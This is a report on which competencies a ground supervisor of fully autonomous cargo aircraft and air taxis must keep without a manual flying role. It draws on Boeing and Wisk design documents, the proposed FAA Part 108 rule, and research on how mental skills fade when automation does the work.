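# Competencies a supervisor of fully autonomous aircraft must keep when there is no manual flying role

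## What the supervisor still does, and which competencies that takes

A supervisor of fully autonomous aircraft is responsible, from the ground, for one or more aircraft that fly themselves. On some cargo aircraft and air taxis now in development, the supervisor cannot steer. The supervisor can tell an aircraft to wait, go somewhere else, land or, in some designs, irreversibly end its flight. Software on board and on the ground flies the aircraft, plans its route and handles most faults.

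Airline pilots also leave most of the flying to software, but they can take manual control and they train for when they must. A supervisor of a fully autonomous aircraft doesn't have that option, so the job doesn't require manual flying skill, but this leaves open which other skills it still needs.

A competency is the combination of knowledge, skill and attitude that a person needs to do a task to a stated standard. Skill decay is the loss of skill or knowledge through lack of use, and it affects mental skills as well as manual ones. The supervisor's work can be divided into four competencies. Systems knowledge is understanding the automation well enough to predict what it will do next, with or without a command. Airspace awareness is knowing the traffic, weather, restrictions and landing sites around each aircraft and how they will change. Judgement is deciding whether the automation's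 current plan is good enough or needs intervention. Contingency decision-making is choosing which command to give, to which aircraft and by when, once something has gone wrong.

Most research on how people keep or lose such competencies has studied airline pilots and students. Developers' publications about supervisors are mainly design documents and role descriptions. These are good evidence of what a supervisor is meant to do, but they include almost no data on how well people do it.

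### Steering and commanding

Manual flying, or inner-loop control, is direct, continuous control of the aircraft's attitude, speed and thrust. When a gust lifts a wing, for example, the pilot corrects, then eases off as the wing comes down. Each cycle takes about a second and repeats for as long as the pilot is flying. A high-level command sets a goal, such as a landing site, and leaves the inner-loop control to the automation. The supervisor may go an hour giving one command or none.

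A supervisor's mistakes can also take longer to notice than a pilot's. A pilot who over-corrects sees the result at once and fixes it, but when a supervisor picks the wrong landing site, the automation flies there as precisely as it would to a good one. The mistake may only become apparent minutes later, when the battery is low and the better sites are out of reach.

NASA's *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations* (Lacher, 2025) is an early account of the supervisor's role. It collects the ideas of a government and industry working group on m:N operations, in which a few people (m) supervise a larger number of aircraft (N) at once. The group kept the word "pilot" for whoever has command authority over the aircraft, but accepted that this person may have no inner-loop control and may influence the flight path only through high-level guidance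 and supervision. It assumed that pilots in this sense would have qualifications "commensurate with their duties", not necessarily the licence, training or experience of today's pilots.

That phrase is sensible, but someone still has to list the duties. The paper also carries little authority, since Lacher presents it as neither a consensus of the group nor an official NASA position. One of its peer reviewers, Erick Corona, works for Wisk, a developer with a direct interest in the answer.

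Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary in California, is building a four-passenger electric air taxi with no pilot on board. According to Wisk's *Creating a New Role in Aviation*, a "multi-vehicle supervisor" starts each flight, monitors it and talks to air traffic control. During the flight, the supervisor can redirect the aircraft to an alternate landing site, redirect it to comply with a controller's instruction, or order an immediate precautionary landing. The supervisor has no stick or pedals. Wisk does not mention a hold or termination command, but it lists its commands only as examples, so the aircraft may still have them.

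A longer document fills in the division of labour. In Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023), written with Wisk, the split has three layers:

- Stability and inner-loop control belong to the automation alone, and no human can intervene.
- In contingencies and emergencies the automation acts first, under supervision, and the supervisor can override it while the data link works.
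- Ordinary navigation follows a fixed sequence along predefined routes, which a human has to set going.

The supervisor's first decision, before take-off, is whether to accept what Boeing calls the mission intent: the route, weather, predicted energy use, reserves and alternate landing sites. A fleet manager, who does the job of an airline dispatcher, prepares it. A supervisor who accepts it becomes responsible for that aircraft's safety and has the final word on later changes. Under Boeing's plan, one person may do this for up to three aircraft.

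One of the commands falls between steering and setting goals. Controllers sometimes give an aircraft a vector, which is a heading to fly, and Boeing would let the supervisor pass on a heading and an altitude through something like an autopilot panel. This is still not manual flying, because the automation banks the aircraft and holds the height, but for those few minutes the supervisor is choosing the path turn by turn. Boeing expects such cases to be rare and suggests giving the supervisor fewer aircraft while they last.

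### The commands one by one

The decision a supervisor makes most often is to leave the automation alone. This counts as a decision whenever the supervisor could have intervened and had some reason to consider it. In Boeing's design, for example, the automation can turn an aircraft sharply to avoid another without asking anyone, and the return to course may be automatic or may wait for the supervisor's command. The supervisor has to recognise the turn as an avoidance manoeuvre, keep from countermanding it, and know whether the aircraft is now waiting for an instruction. Wisk has the system notify the supervisor of such manoeuvres, which helps with recognising them but does little for the other two tasks. Long stretches of watching are also a problem, and Boeing concedes that "people are poor at simple monitoring functions".

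When an aircraft might need to hold, the supervisor decides whether waiting will help, where the aircraft should wait and when it has waited too long. The automation flies the pattern and tracks the energy. Even a short hold uses a substantial part of a battery aircraft's energy. Boeing describes trips of 30 to 60 nautical miles at 110 to 120 knots, so a five-minute hold at cruising speed uses roughly ten nautical miles of range, or a sixth of the longest trip. Hovering uses even more energy. All this comes out of the margin above the final reserve, which is the energy or fuel that must remain unused at landing except in an emergency. Boeing also hopes to carry less spare energy than the present rules for instrument flight require, arguing that close monitoring of the battery would keep flights equally safe. If regulators agree, a supervisor will have less time to reconsider a decision.

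A diversion sends the aircraft to a different landing site. The supervisor decides that the original destination is no longer good enough and selects or approves another. The automation works out the path, checks the energy, flies the approach and lands. Boeing has the aircraft keep a running list of its best alternatives, so the supervisor usually has options to choose from. The supervisor may have to add information about the state of the sites and the effect on other aircraft. If a storm closes one landing pad, a supervisor's three aircraft may all need another site, and the automation on each could propose the same nearest pad. Someone then has to notice the conflict, unless the ground software has already reserved the space.

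Returning is a diversion to the departure site. People like it because the site is familiar and was open a few minutes ago, which makes it easy to choose too late. An aircraft flying at 120 knots airspeed with a 20-knot tailwind covers 35 nautical miles in 15 minutes. On the way back the tailwind becomes a headwind, so the ground speed drops from 140 to 100 knots and the same distance takes 21 minutes. The automation can and should do this calculation, but the supervisor needs enough of a feel for it to be suspicious of returning as a default.

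A supervisor who orders an aircraft to land immediately decides that staying in the air to reach a prepared pad is worse than landing on whatever ground is near. In Boeing's design, the automation may choose the emergency landing zone from the aircraft's energy state and its information about nearby zones, and the aircraft has systems for avoiding hazards on the ground. The supervisor might have information that those systems lack, for instance that a sports field listed as empty in the database has a match on it that afternoon. The supervisor also has to judge how soon the aircraft must land, since a smoking battery calls for the nearest open ground, while an overheating motor may leave two minutes to reach somewhere better.

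Flight termination is a deliberate, irreversible end to a flight, chosen to limit harm to people on the ground or in the air. Depending on the design, it may mean cutting the motors or releasing a parachute. The supervisor decides that control is permanently lost and that the aircraft will do less damage if it comes down now than if it flies on. The automation then carries out the sequence, after which the supervisor can no longer control the aircraft. Terminating the flight of a small drone heading towards an airport is a hard but understandable choice, whereas termination is almost unusable with passengers on board.

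All of these commands need a working data link between the supervisor and the aircraft. If the link is lost, the supervisor can no longer override the aircraft. Boeing has the aircraft continue on its approved plan and broadcast transponder code 7400, which alerts controllers to the lost link. The supervisor contacts air traffic control by other means and confirms that the code is showing. The controller wants the supervisor to say accurately where the aircraft will go next.

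The following table matches the six commands to the four competencies, based on an analysis of what each decision requires. No regulator has adopted this analysis.

| Command | Systems knowledge | Airspace awareness | Judgement | Contingency decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the automation alone | What the aircraft will do next, and whether it is waiting for an instruction | Whether weather, traffic or a closed pad will spoil the plan | Is the present plan good enough? | When to look again, and what would change the answer |
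| Hold | Energy used while waiting, and what the automation does when energy runs low | How long the obstruction will last, and whether the holding area stays clear | Will waiting improve anything? | How long to wait, and which command comes next |
| Divert | Which routes and sites the automation can accept | Which sites are open and what lies on the way | Has the destination really become unusable? | Which site, which aircraft first, and the latest moment to choose |
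| Return | Energy needed for the way back | Wind, and whether the departure pad is still free | Is the way back better than the way ahead? | The last point at which returning is possible |
| Land now | How the automation picks a landing zone | People and obstacles at that zone | Is the fault bad enough to give up a prepared pad? | Now, or in two minutes over better ground |
| Terminate | What the sequence does, and where the aircraft will fall | Who is underneath and close by | Is control truly gone? | The boundary that the aircraft must not cross |

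Every cell in the table is filled, but the balance of competencies varies a good deal between tasks. Leaving the automation alone takes mostly judgement, while handling a diversion with three aircraft in the air is mostly a contingency decision under time pressure.

### What remains of the remote pilot's competencies

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets civil aviation standards, has a competency framework for remote pilots. It closely follows the one for airline pilots and has eight headings: applying procedures and complying with regulations, communication, managing the flight path through automation, managing the flight path manually, leadership and teamwork, problem-solving and decision-making, situation awareness, and workload management.

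Removing manual control leaves seven of the eight competencies, but it also affects the related ones that manual control supports. A remote pilot who loses track of what the autopilot is doing can disconnect it and fly manually, whereas a supervisor in the same confusion can only give another command to the same automation. The supervisor manages the flight path entirely through automation, and has to understand that automation without manual control to fall back on.

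The seven headings map unevenly onto the four competencies. Managing the flight path through automation is largely systems knowledge. Situation awareness covers airspace awareness and awareness of the aircraft's own state. Problem-solving and decision-making divides into judgement, before it is clear that anything is wrong, and contingency decision-making afterwards. The other four headings (procedures, communication, teamwork and workload) have no column in the table because every command requires them. For example, a diversion fails if the supervisor chooses the right site but reads the instruction to the controller with the wrong aircraft's call sign.

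ICAO built this framework for people who may have to fly by hand, and nobody has shown that it is complete for people who never do. It is conspicuously weak for m:N operations because its headings were developed for a crew with one aircraft. Dividing attention among three aircraft, or handing two of them to a colleague while the third is in trouble, fits only awkwardly under "workload management". Boeing treats such handovers as a normal part of handling an emergency.

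### The two roles in the proposed US rule

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is preparing a rule, Part 108, that would govern drone flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight. The rule starts from the organisation instead of the pilot. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 under the title *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*.

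The proposal has two roles with easily confused names. The operations supervisor, whom the company must appoint, holds a management post. According to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025), this person is responsible for overall safety, compliance and the adequacy of staff training. The flight coordinator watches the aircraft, has "tactical oversight" and may monitor several drones at once, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*. The flight coordinator is therefore the nearest match to a supervisor in the sense used for air taxis. The proposal also restricts what the flight coordinator can do to the aircraft, under the label of simplified user interaction. If the automation fails to do its job, the person overseeing it will have "very little control over the aircraft", according to DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules* (2025).

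Neither role needs a pilot's certificate in the usual sense. *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* (Commercial UAV News) describes a shift from certifying individuals to holding the company accountable, and *FAA's Proposed Part 108 Rule* (Autonomy Global) describes recurrent training that the operator runs for each role. ICAO names the competencies it expects pilots to demonstrate, while Part 108 would name the roles and leave much of the training content to the operator, so two companies could train flight coordinators to noticeably different standards for the same work. These descriptions of Part 108 come from the trade press and training firms, some of which sell courses in the subject, and they concern a draft rule.

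The rule would not cover the larger aircraft anyway. Roberson, Inman and Yepez (2025), in *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*, give its limits as 400 feet above the ground and 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) including payload. Aerospace America notes that the maximum is lower for many categories of operation. Boeing's air taxis would carry passengers above 400 feet, and Boeing assumes that their operators will hold the certificates that charter companies and airlines hold today. Part 108 matters for the supervisors of such aircraft as a precedent, but it is not yet in force. An executive order set a deadline for the final rule, which DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) calculates as 2 April 2026, and the FAA missed it. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reported that the FAA sent its final text on 10 July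 to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal rules. The text was still there on 3 December 2026, and AVweb reports a statutory deadline of 7 December. No news of publication had appeared by 4 December, and the final wording on the two roles was not public.

### A test for what to keep

Neither ICAO's headings nor the proposed roles give a way of telling which pieces of knowledge a supervisor can safely do without. A workable test has three parts, and a competence has to pass all of them to earn regular practice and checking:

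1. At least one command depends on it, including the decision to give no command.
2. Nothing else in the system supplies it independently.
3. An error would be costly.

Crosswind landing technique fails the first part of the test. It is very important to the landing, but the automation lands the aircraft, and none of the supervisor's commands depend on how it moves the controls. Knowing how much crosswind the aircraft can take is different, because a diversion may depend on it. Keeping clear of nearby traffic from second to second mostly fails the second part, because the aircraft has its own system for detecting and avoiding traffic, and in controlled airspace a controller also separates aircraft. Choosing between two open pads at similar distances, one of them nearer to the railway station, fails the third part, because a wrong choice only means that some passengers take a taxi.

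Knowing what an aircraft will do after it loses its link meets the test, but only if the first part is read generously. The supervisor cannot command that aircraft, but can command the others and tell a controller what to expect, and the controller will move traffic based on that information. Information that leads someone else to act should count as a command for this purpose.

A supervisor's check adds something only if it draws on an independent source. Two sources are independent if the failure that corrupts one leaves the other intact. Suppose a faulty sensor makes the battery look fuller than it is. The aircraft plans with the wrong figure, the ground software checks the plan against the same figure, and the supervisor's screen displays it, so all three rely on one source. Reading the screen adds no further check, but a supervisor who knows that an aircraft 20 minutes into a headwind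 never has that much charge left provides a second source, even if that knowledge is rough. A competency that consists only of repeating what the display shows is therefore not worth a training budget.

The developer is the obvious candidate to apply the test, but it has an interest in the result. AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026) reports that Wisk considers one supervisor for three aircraft essential to an affordable service. Every competence that passes the test adds training time and makes that ratio harder to reach. Anyone who claims that the automation already supplies something should demonstrate that it still does so when the first source has failed.

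### Must a supervisor know what a pilot knows?

One argument for pilot-like knowledge is that the supervisor keeps a pilot's duties apart from the flying. Boeing gives its supervisor final authority over the flight, requires a review of all the available information before departure, and makes the supervisor responsible for verifying that the route avoids weather, terrain and traffic. Checking a route for dangerous weather probably takes roughly what a pilot knows about weather. In *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, Duquette, a former licensed dispatcher, wants a higher bar of accountability for everyone who makes operational decisions under Part 108. Drone U goes further in *Part 108* and asks the FAA to keep a manual override for degraded conditions, which would bring manual flying back into the job. Drone U trains drone pilots, so it stands to gain from this, but its worry about having no fallback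 is fair. However, an override depends on the skill of the person using it, and someone who takes control once in several years over a delayed link may well make matters worse.

The developers are on the other side. Gary Gysin of Wisk, interviewed for Roland Berger's *Urban Air Mobility Targeting autonomous flight operations from the beginning*, called the role "more akin to ATC than a traditional pilot". The comparison is a good one, because controllers keep aircraft apart all day and know how quickly each type climbs and turns, but are not required to fly. Wisk also points out that current medical rules exclude people who could do this work, such as a wheelchair user who could not qualify for an airline cockpit. Most of a pilot's training hours go into handling the aircraft, and for a supervisor nearly all of that fails the first part of the test. A pilot's licence also doesn't certify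 the ability to watch three aircraft at once.

The two sides differ most over whether designers can list in advance the situations in which the supervisor will matter. If they can, training supervisors only on those situations works. But Boeing assigns foreseeable contingencies to the automation, which runs pre-programmed procedures for events such as lost link, loss of satellite navigation and propulsion failures. The supervisor's real decisions then disproportionately involve situations that the designers did not foresee, or foresaw and got wrong. Training that covers only the listed situations would prepare the supervisor best for the events that least require intervention.

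This work favours broad knowledge of a few subjects: energy and wind, weather, air traffic controllers' habits, and the logic of the automation. A pilot's licence is not an advantage in itself. A dispatcher or controller might reach the standard sooner than a pilot in some of these subjects and later in others. Wisk leaves open whether its supervisors should be commercial pilots, air traffic controllers or both.

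Direct evidence could narrow the disagreement. Wisk has tested its supervisor interface with both pilots and non-pilots, which is close to the comparison needed, but it has not released the specific findings. In 2026 Wisk and NASA simulated one supervisor overseeing three aircraft on instrument routes south of San Francisco, with controllers speaking directly to the supervisors in routine and contingency situations. They measured response times, situational awareness and workload, but AIN's report gives no results.

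## How mental skills are lost when automation does the work

Suppose an aircraft turns back too late because its supervisor did not notice that a rising headwind had ruled out the return. There are four possible explanations. The supervisor may once have been good at estimating whether an aircraft could get back, but has not done it for eight months. The supervisor may still be good at it but had stopped following the flight. The supervisor may never have learned to make the estimate, having only ever read the answer off a screen. Or the supervisor may have made the estimate correctly for the software the aircraft ran last month, before an update changed how much energy it reserves for landing.

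A supervisor may lack a competence because of disuse, disengagement while watching, never having learned the skill, or obsolete knowledge. Only disuse and disengagement are skill decay in the ordinary sense. A skill that was never learned cannot fade, and a supervisor may still clearly remember a rule that a software update has made obsolete. The incident might look the same from outside in all four cases, but the remedies differ. Practice helps with disuse, does little for a supervisor whose attention had wandered, and does harm if it rehearses a rule that the software no longer follows.

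### Disuse

Bainbridge (1983) set out the classic argument about unused knowledge in *Ironies of Automation*. She was writing mostly about industrial plants, where an operator watches automatic controls and takes over when they fail. Taking over requires manual skill to stabilise the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. A supervisor who cannot steer the aircraft has no use for the manual skill but still needs the full cognitive skill.

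An operator who meets an unusual fault has to devise a strategy for it, which requires knowing how the plant behaves. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve such knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and gave the example of a subject they passed an exam in at school and have not thought about since. Because good automation gives operators few occasions to use this knowledge, she concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

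Bainbridge made an argument and reported no experiment of her own, but an earlier aviation experiment had measured some of what she described. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), in *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills*, trained people until they were proficient at flying on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. According to Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, the hand-eye skills of scanning instruments and moving the controls lasted surprisingly well if people had learned them well to begin with, but cognitive skills deteriorated significantly. These included recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps remained, picturing the aircraft's position, doing mental arithmetic and recognising abnormal situations.

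The difference may arise because a moving needle shows a pilot what to correct next, whereas nothing on the panel prompts the fourth step of a procedure. Casner and colleagues see the same distinction in the rules on recent experience. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

Four months is a short gap, though, and hand-eye skill also has limits. The research organisation MITRE (2021) reviewed an experiment in which 465 male students practised keeping a moving target centred for either one hour or eight. Those who practised longer tracked the target better, but after a two-year gap the two groups performed equally well. In a related experiment with 538 students, those with more training needed proportionately fewer attempts to regain their old level. Thorough training may therefore shorten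 a refresher even when it no longer improves the first attempt after a gap.

For rarely used commands, a supervisor who works every week is much like a pilot who has stopped flying, so disuse has to be counted separately for each command. Someone who approves ten flight plans a day gets plenty of practice at that, but may still go two years without ordering an aircraft to land on the nearest open ground.

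### Disengagement while watching

Bainbridge also described a loss that happens within a single shift. An operator in active control keeps in mind the results of earlier predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. For example, the operator knows that a tank will be full in ten minutes, so a particular valve comes next. Bainbridge called this working storage. It takes time to build, and she noted that operators of manual plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking over. An operator who has only been watching and suddenly has to act must decide on minimal information.

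The supervisor needs to know, for example, that one aircraft has a comfortable margin, that another must choose between two pads within five minutes, and that a third is waiting for a controller. A screen can display the figures, but the supervisor still has to work out what they mean. Bainbridge doubted that watching alone would keep people engaged. She cited evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

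A supervisor who loses the picture in this way could rebuild it in a spare quarter of an hour. The longer-term worry is that a person who habitually stops following the flight also stops practising prediction. If so, active watching should preserve mental skills that fade with passive watching. Casner and colleagues set out to test this.

### Sixteen airline pilots without their automation

The participants were 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, seven captains and nine first officers. They averaged 17,844 hours of flying, including 623 in the past year, so they still flew regularly. They flew a NASA simulator into Memphis, an airport new to most of them, with a copilot who carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated.

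The hand-flying test used three levels of automation:

- In full autoflight, the autopilot and autothrottle flew the programmed route.
- In manual control, the pilot moved the controls by following the flight director, a display cue that shows which inputs to make, while the autothrottle managed the thrust.
- In raw data, the pilot flew from the basic instruments, without autopilot or flight director.

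Every pilot flew an arrival at all three levels, then an approach and a missed approach (abandoning the landing and climbing away) at the two manual levels. Straying more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude counted as an error, as did letting the course needle reach the end of its scale.

Pilots still flew fairly well by hand. The few who left the guidance beams on the approach noticed quickly and went around. The exception was speed during the missed approach, where pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments (38%) in one manual condition and 2 of 32 in the other. Casner and colleagues list the 38% under raw data in their table but attribute it to the flight-director condition in their text. The table seems more plausible, since raw-data pilots also had to manage the thrust themselves.

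For the navigation test, the experimenters took away the flight management computer, which follows a programmed route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. The pilots had to navigate by VOR, an older radio-beacon system that required them to reset their equipment at each stage of the route. None of the 16 reported practising this, even occasionally. Fifteen could still tune a beacon and fifteen could fly to it, so they mostly remembered how the equipment worked.

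The 16 pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight. Seven misplaced the missed approach point, where a pilot who still cannot see the runway has to give up the landing. Four of those seven had not set the final approach course printed on their chart and passed at least two nautical miles to the east. The other three announced the point at least three nautical miles too early or too late. Six pilots failed to fly the published heading on the missed approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four failed to descend to an altitude that they had read off the chart and said aloud. Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without a navigation error.

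Finally, the experimenters introduced three instrument faults, having secretly disabled the system that would normally announce them.

| What pilots did | Lagging altimeter | Skewed heading indicator | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the problem | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or neared a stall | 75% | 38% | 94% |

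All 16 pilots noticed and remarked on the faulty altimeter, but only 11 (69%) compared it with another one in the cockpit that was working. All five who made no comparison strayed from their altitude. So did seven of the 11 who made one, perhaps because they looked too late or did not trust what they saw.

The airspeed fault was harder because the experimenters had blocked the sensors behind every airspeed display, so pilots had no correct reading for comparison. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Eight had no more than two warnings before they resolved the problem, and the other eight had between 4 and 13. Pilots who reported practising puzzling indications in their airline's recurrent training did no better on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures.

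Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors, with a correlation of .56 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). They also had more stall warnings during the airspeed fault, with a correlation of .76. Unrelated thoughts had no significant relationship with hand-flying errors. Casner and colleagues took this as support for the idea that pilots keep their mental skills by following what the automation does and lose them by letting it work without following along.

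### Whether the pilots had really lost anything

This experiment measured the pilots only once, so it cannot show that their skills decayed. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines precisely what a researcher would have to show. The measure, λ, is how well people decide without help after a period of assistance, minus how well the same people would have decided at that moment if they had never had the assistance. A negative λ means that the assistance has made them worse at deciding without help.

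Casner and colleagues measured unaided performance but could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost, because the study had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that had spent those years navigating by beacon. All 16 pilots said they had practised VOR navigation considerably in their primary training, so some loss is likely, but a few may have been mediocre at it all along.

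The contrast between lasting manual skills and fading mental skills is also weaker than it looks, since hand flying may have lasted better partly because the pilots did more of it. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, though only two ever practised with the flight director off as well, and none practised with beacons.

Other researchers have found more serious losses in hand flying. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, gave airline pilots a demanding manual task, and an examiner rated a significant proportion of them as poor. Recent handling practice affected their performance more than long experience did. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand and concluded that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills.

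An airline dividing its simulator hours needs to know whether manual or mental skills fade faster. A supervisor's employer has no manual skills to maintain, so it only needs to know that mental skills fade enough to matter. Mengelkoch and colleagues' before-and-after test is better evidence of this than the 747 experiment.

The correlations are also uncertain. With 16 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .09 to .83 for the correlation of .56, and from about .42 to .91 for the correlation of .76, so the relationships are probably real but could be weak or very strong. They also come from a single day, and a pilot who slept badly would report more wandering thoughts and make more errors without having lost any skill over the years. The data therefore fit a lapse of attention on the day about as well as they fit long-term decay, and a supervisor is exposed to both.

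### Which of the tested tasks a supervisor still has

The experimenters removed equipment that a supervisor would normally keep. A supervisor has a map and alerts, but cannot tune beacons as a substitute if those fail. The 44% figure therefore does not estimate how often supervisors would lose track of an aircraft.

Several of the tested tasks are not part of a supervisor's job: tuning beacons, setting an approach course, holding an altitude by hand and recovering from a stall.

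A supervisor of autonomous aircraft still has to follow the flight's progress. Casner and colleagues traced the serious navigation errors to pilots who did not refer back to the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next. The supervisor has the same tasks, using a planned route on a screen. The map makes it easier to see where the aircraft is, but it is less help in noticing that a required change has not happened. A supervisor who tells a controller that an aircraft will hold, then doesn't notice it flying on, makes much the same error as the pilots who read out an altitude and never descended to it.

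A supervisor must also still recognise and diagnose faults. This is harder in one respect, because the 747 pilots could see a second altimeter, whereas a supervisor's displays may all depend on the same sensor. Switching off the fault warnings was unrealistic for the common failures that designers foresee, but it was a fair test for the unforeseen failures that tend to reach a supervisor.

Supervising several aircraft could either increase or reduce skill loss. A supervisor watching three aircraft has less time to follow each one, but three aircraft also produce roughly three times as many events in a shift, which means more practice and perhaps less boredom. The 747 experiment involved one aircraft at a time, so it does not show which effect is larger.

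### Endoscopists without their software

A recent medical study has the baseline measurement that the 747 experiment lacked. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen. The centres then switched the software on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

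The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, however, and much else changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. The centres also did many more examinations of both kinds, 1,382 in the later period against 795 before, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed up appointments. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

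A few people may also account for most of the effect. Detection rates fell by 15.1 points among the five women endoscopists but by only 2.9 among the 14 men, a change that could easily be chance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that detection of advanced growths did not significantly decline, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. In the journal's later correspondence, the study's lead authors said they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

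A longer study suggests otherwise. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes 53 endoscopists who performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with detection software and some without. Without the software, those who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the rest showed no significant change. This study was not randomised either. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the wider field, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems right.

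If the Polish fall was real, disuse is a poor explanation for it. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience and still did 47% of their later examinations without the software. People don't forget a skill in three months while using it every week. Disengagement fits better, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on the software left doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. A supervisor could be affected the same way within weeks of starting work with good automation, well before any gap in practice appeared in the training records.

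van de Sande and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study, offer a more cheerful reading. Doctors who no longer have to search every frame may put the attention into other parts of the examination. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve what people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. By the same reasoning, a supervisor who stops estimating battery use might get better at spotting conflicts between aircraft. That would be a good trade until the battery figure was wrong.

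The medical evidence applies only loosely to aircraft supervision. An endoscopist holds the instrument and searches for visible growths, and the closest equivalent for a supervisor is noticing something unusual. The studies are much less informative about predicting what an aircraft will do or choosing where to send it.

### Skills that never formed

Bainbridge also worried that knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked. People taught it in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand much of it, because they have no framework to fit it into. She noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

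The same thing could easily happen with the supervision of autonomous aircraft. If the first supervisors are former pilots and controllers, they will bring a feel for wind, weather and traffic that supervisors may not learn on the job. Good early results would then be partly due to their previous careers. An operator that reduced training because of those results might not discover the mistake until it hired people without that background.

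*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes this "never-skilling" from "mis-skilling", in which people learn the errors of the system that assists them. A supervisor who has learned what a normal diversion looks like only by watching the automation could become mis-skilled and accept its habitual mistakes as normal.

Some experimental evidence suggests that help can hinder learning. *Brainrot* (2026) summarises a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to an AI assistant understood concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the assistant passively. Debugging somewhat resembles the supervisor's task, since it means working out why an automatic process has not done what somebody intended.

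*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports on a three-phase experiment with logic puzzles in which AI help was available only in the middle phase. In the last phase, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for people who had not. Participants chose whether to ask, so the weaker solvers may simply have asked more often. A more useful result for this report is that scores achieved with help overestimated how well people later did alone, while unaided scores slightly underestimated it. Solving puzzles is very different from supervising aircraft, but an operator that judges its supervisors by how smoothly their shifts go is relying on the same kind of misleading score.

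### Knowledge that has gone out of date

Software updates create a different problem, because they can make a supervisor's knowledge out of date. Suppose an aircraft used to continue to its destination after losing its link, and a new software version sends it to the nearest suitable pad instead. A supervisor who relies on a perfect memory of the old behaviour will confidently give the controller the wrong information about where the aircraft will go. General ability does not make up for this, and the most experienced supervisors may have the strongest habits to overcome.

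*Ontological deskilling* raises a similar issue in medicine. Clinicians' expertise can suffer when precision medicine redefines a disease, as well as when they hand tasks over to machines, which is the usual explanation. This is only an analogy, and the claim about aircraft rests on reasoning, since none of the experiments above tested how an update affects people's predictions.

Obsolescence differs from decay in ways an operator can use. Decay is gradual and varies from person to person, while an update makes everyone's knowledge wrong on the same day. The operator knows that date in advance and knows which aircraft have the new version. During a staged update, a supervisor with three aircraft may have two versions in the air at once, and has to know which version an aircraft is running before predicting what it will do.

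## Systems knowledge: predicting what the aircraft will do

To predict what an aircraft will do next, a supervisor needs a mental model of the rules its automation follows. According to Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, pilots must know how the system interacts with its environment, but do not need to know the intricacies of the engineering. A supervisor likewise has to know what would make the aircraft turn, but not how the software calculates the turn.

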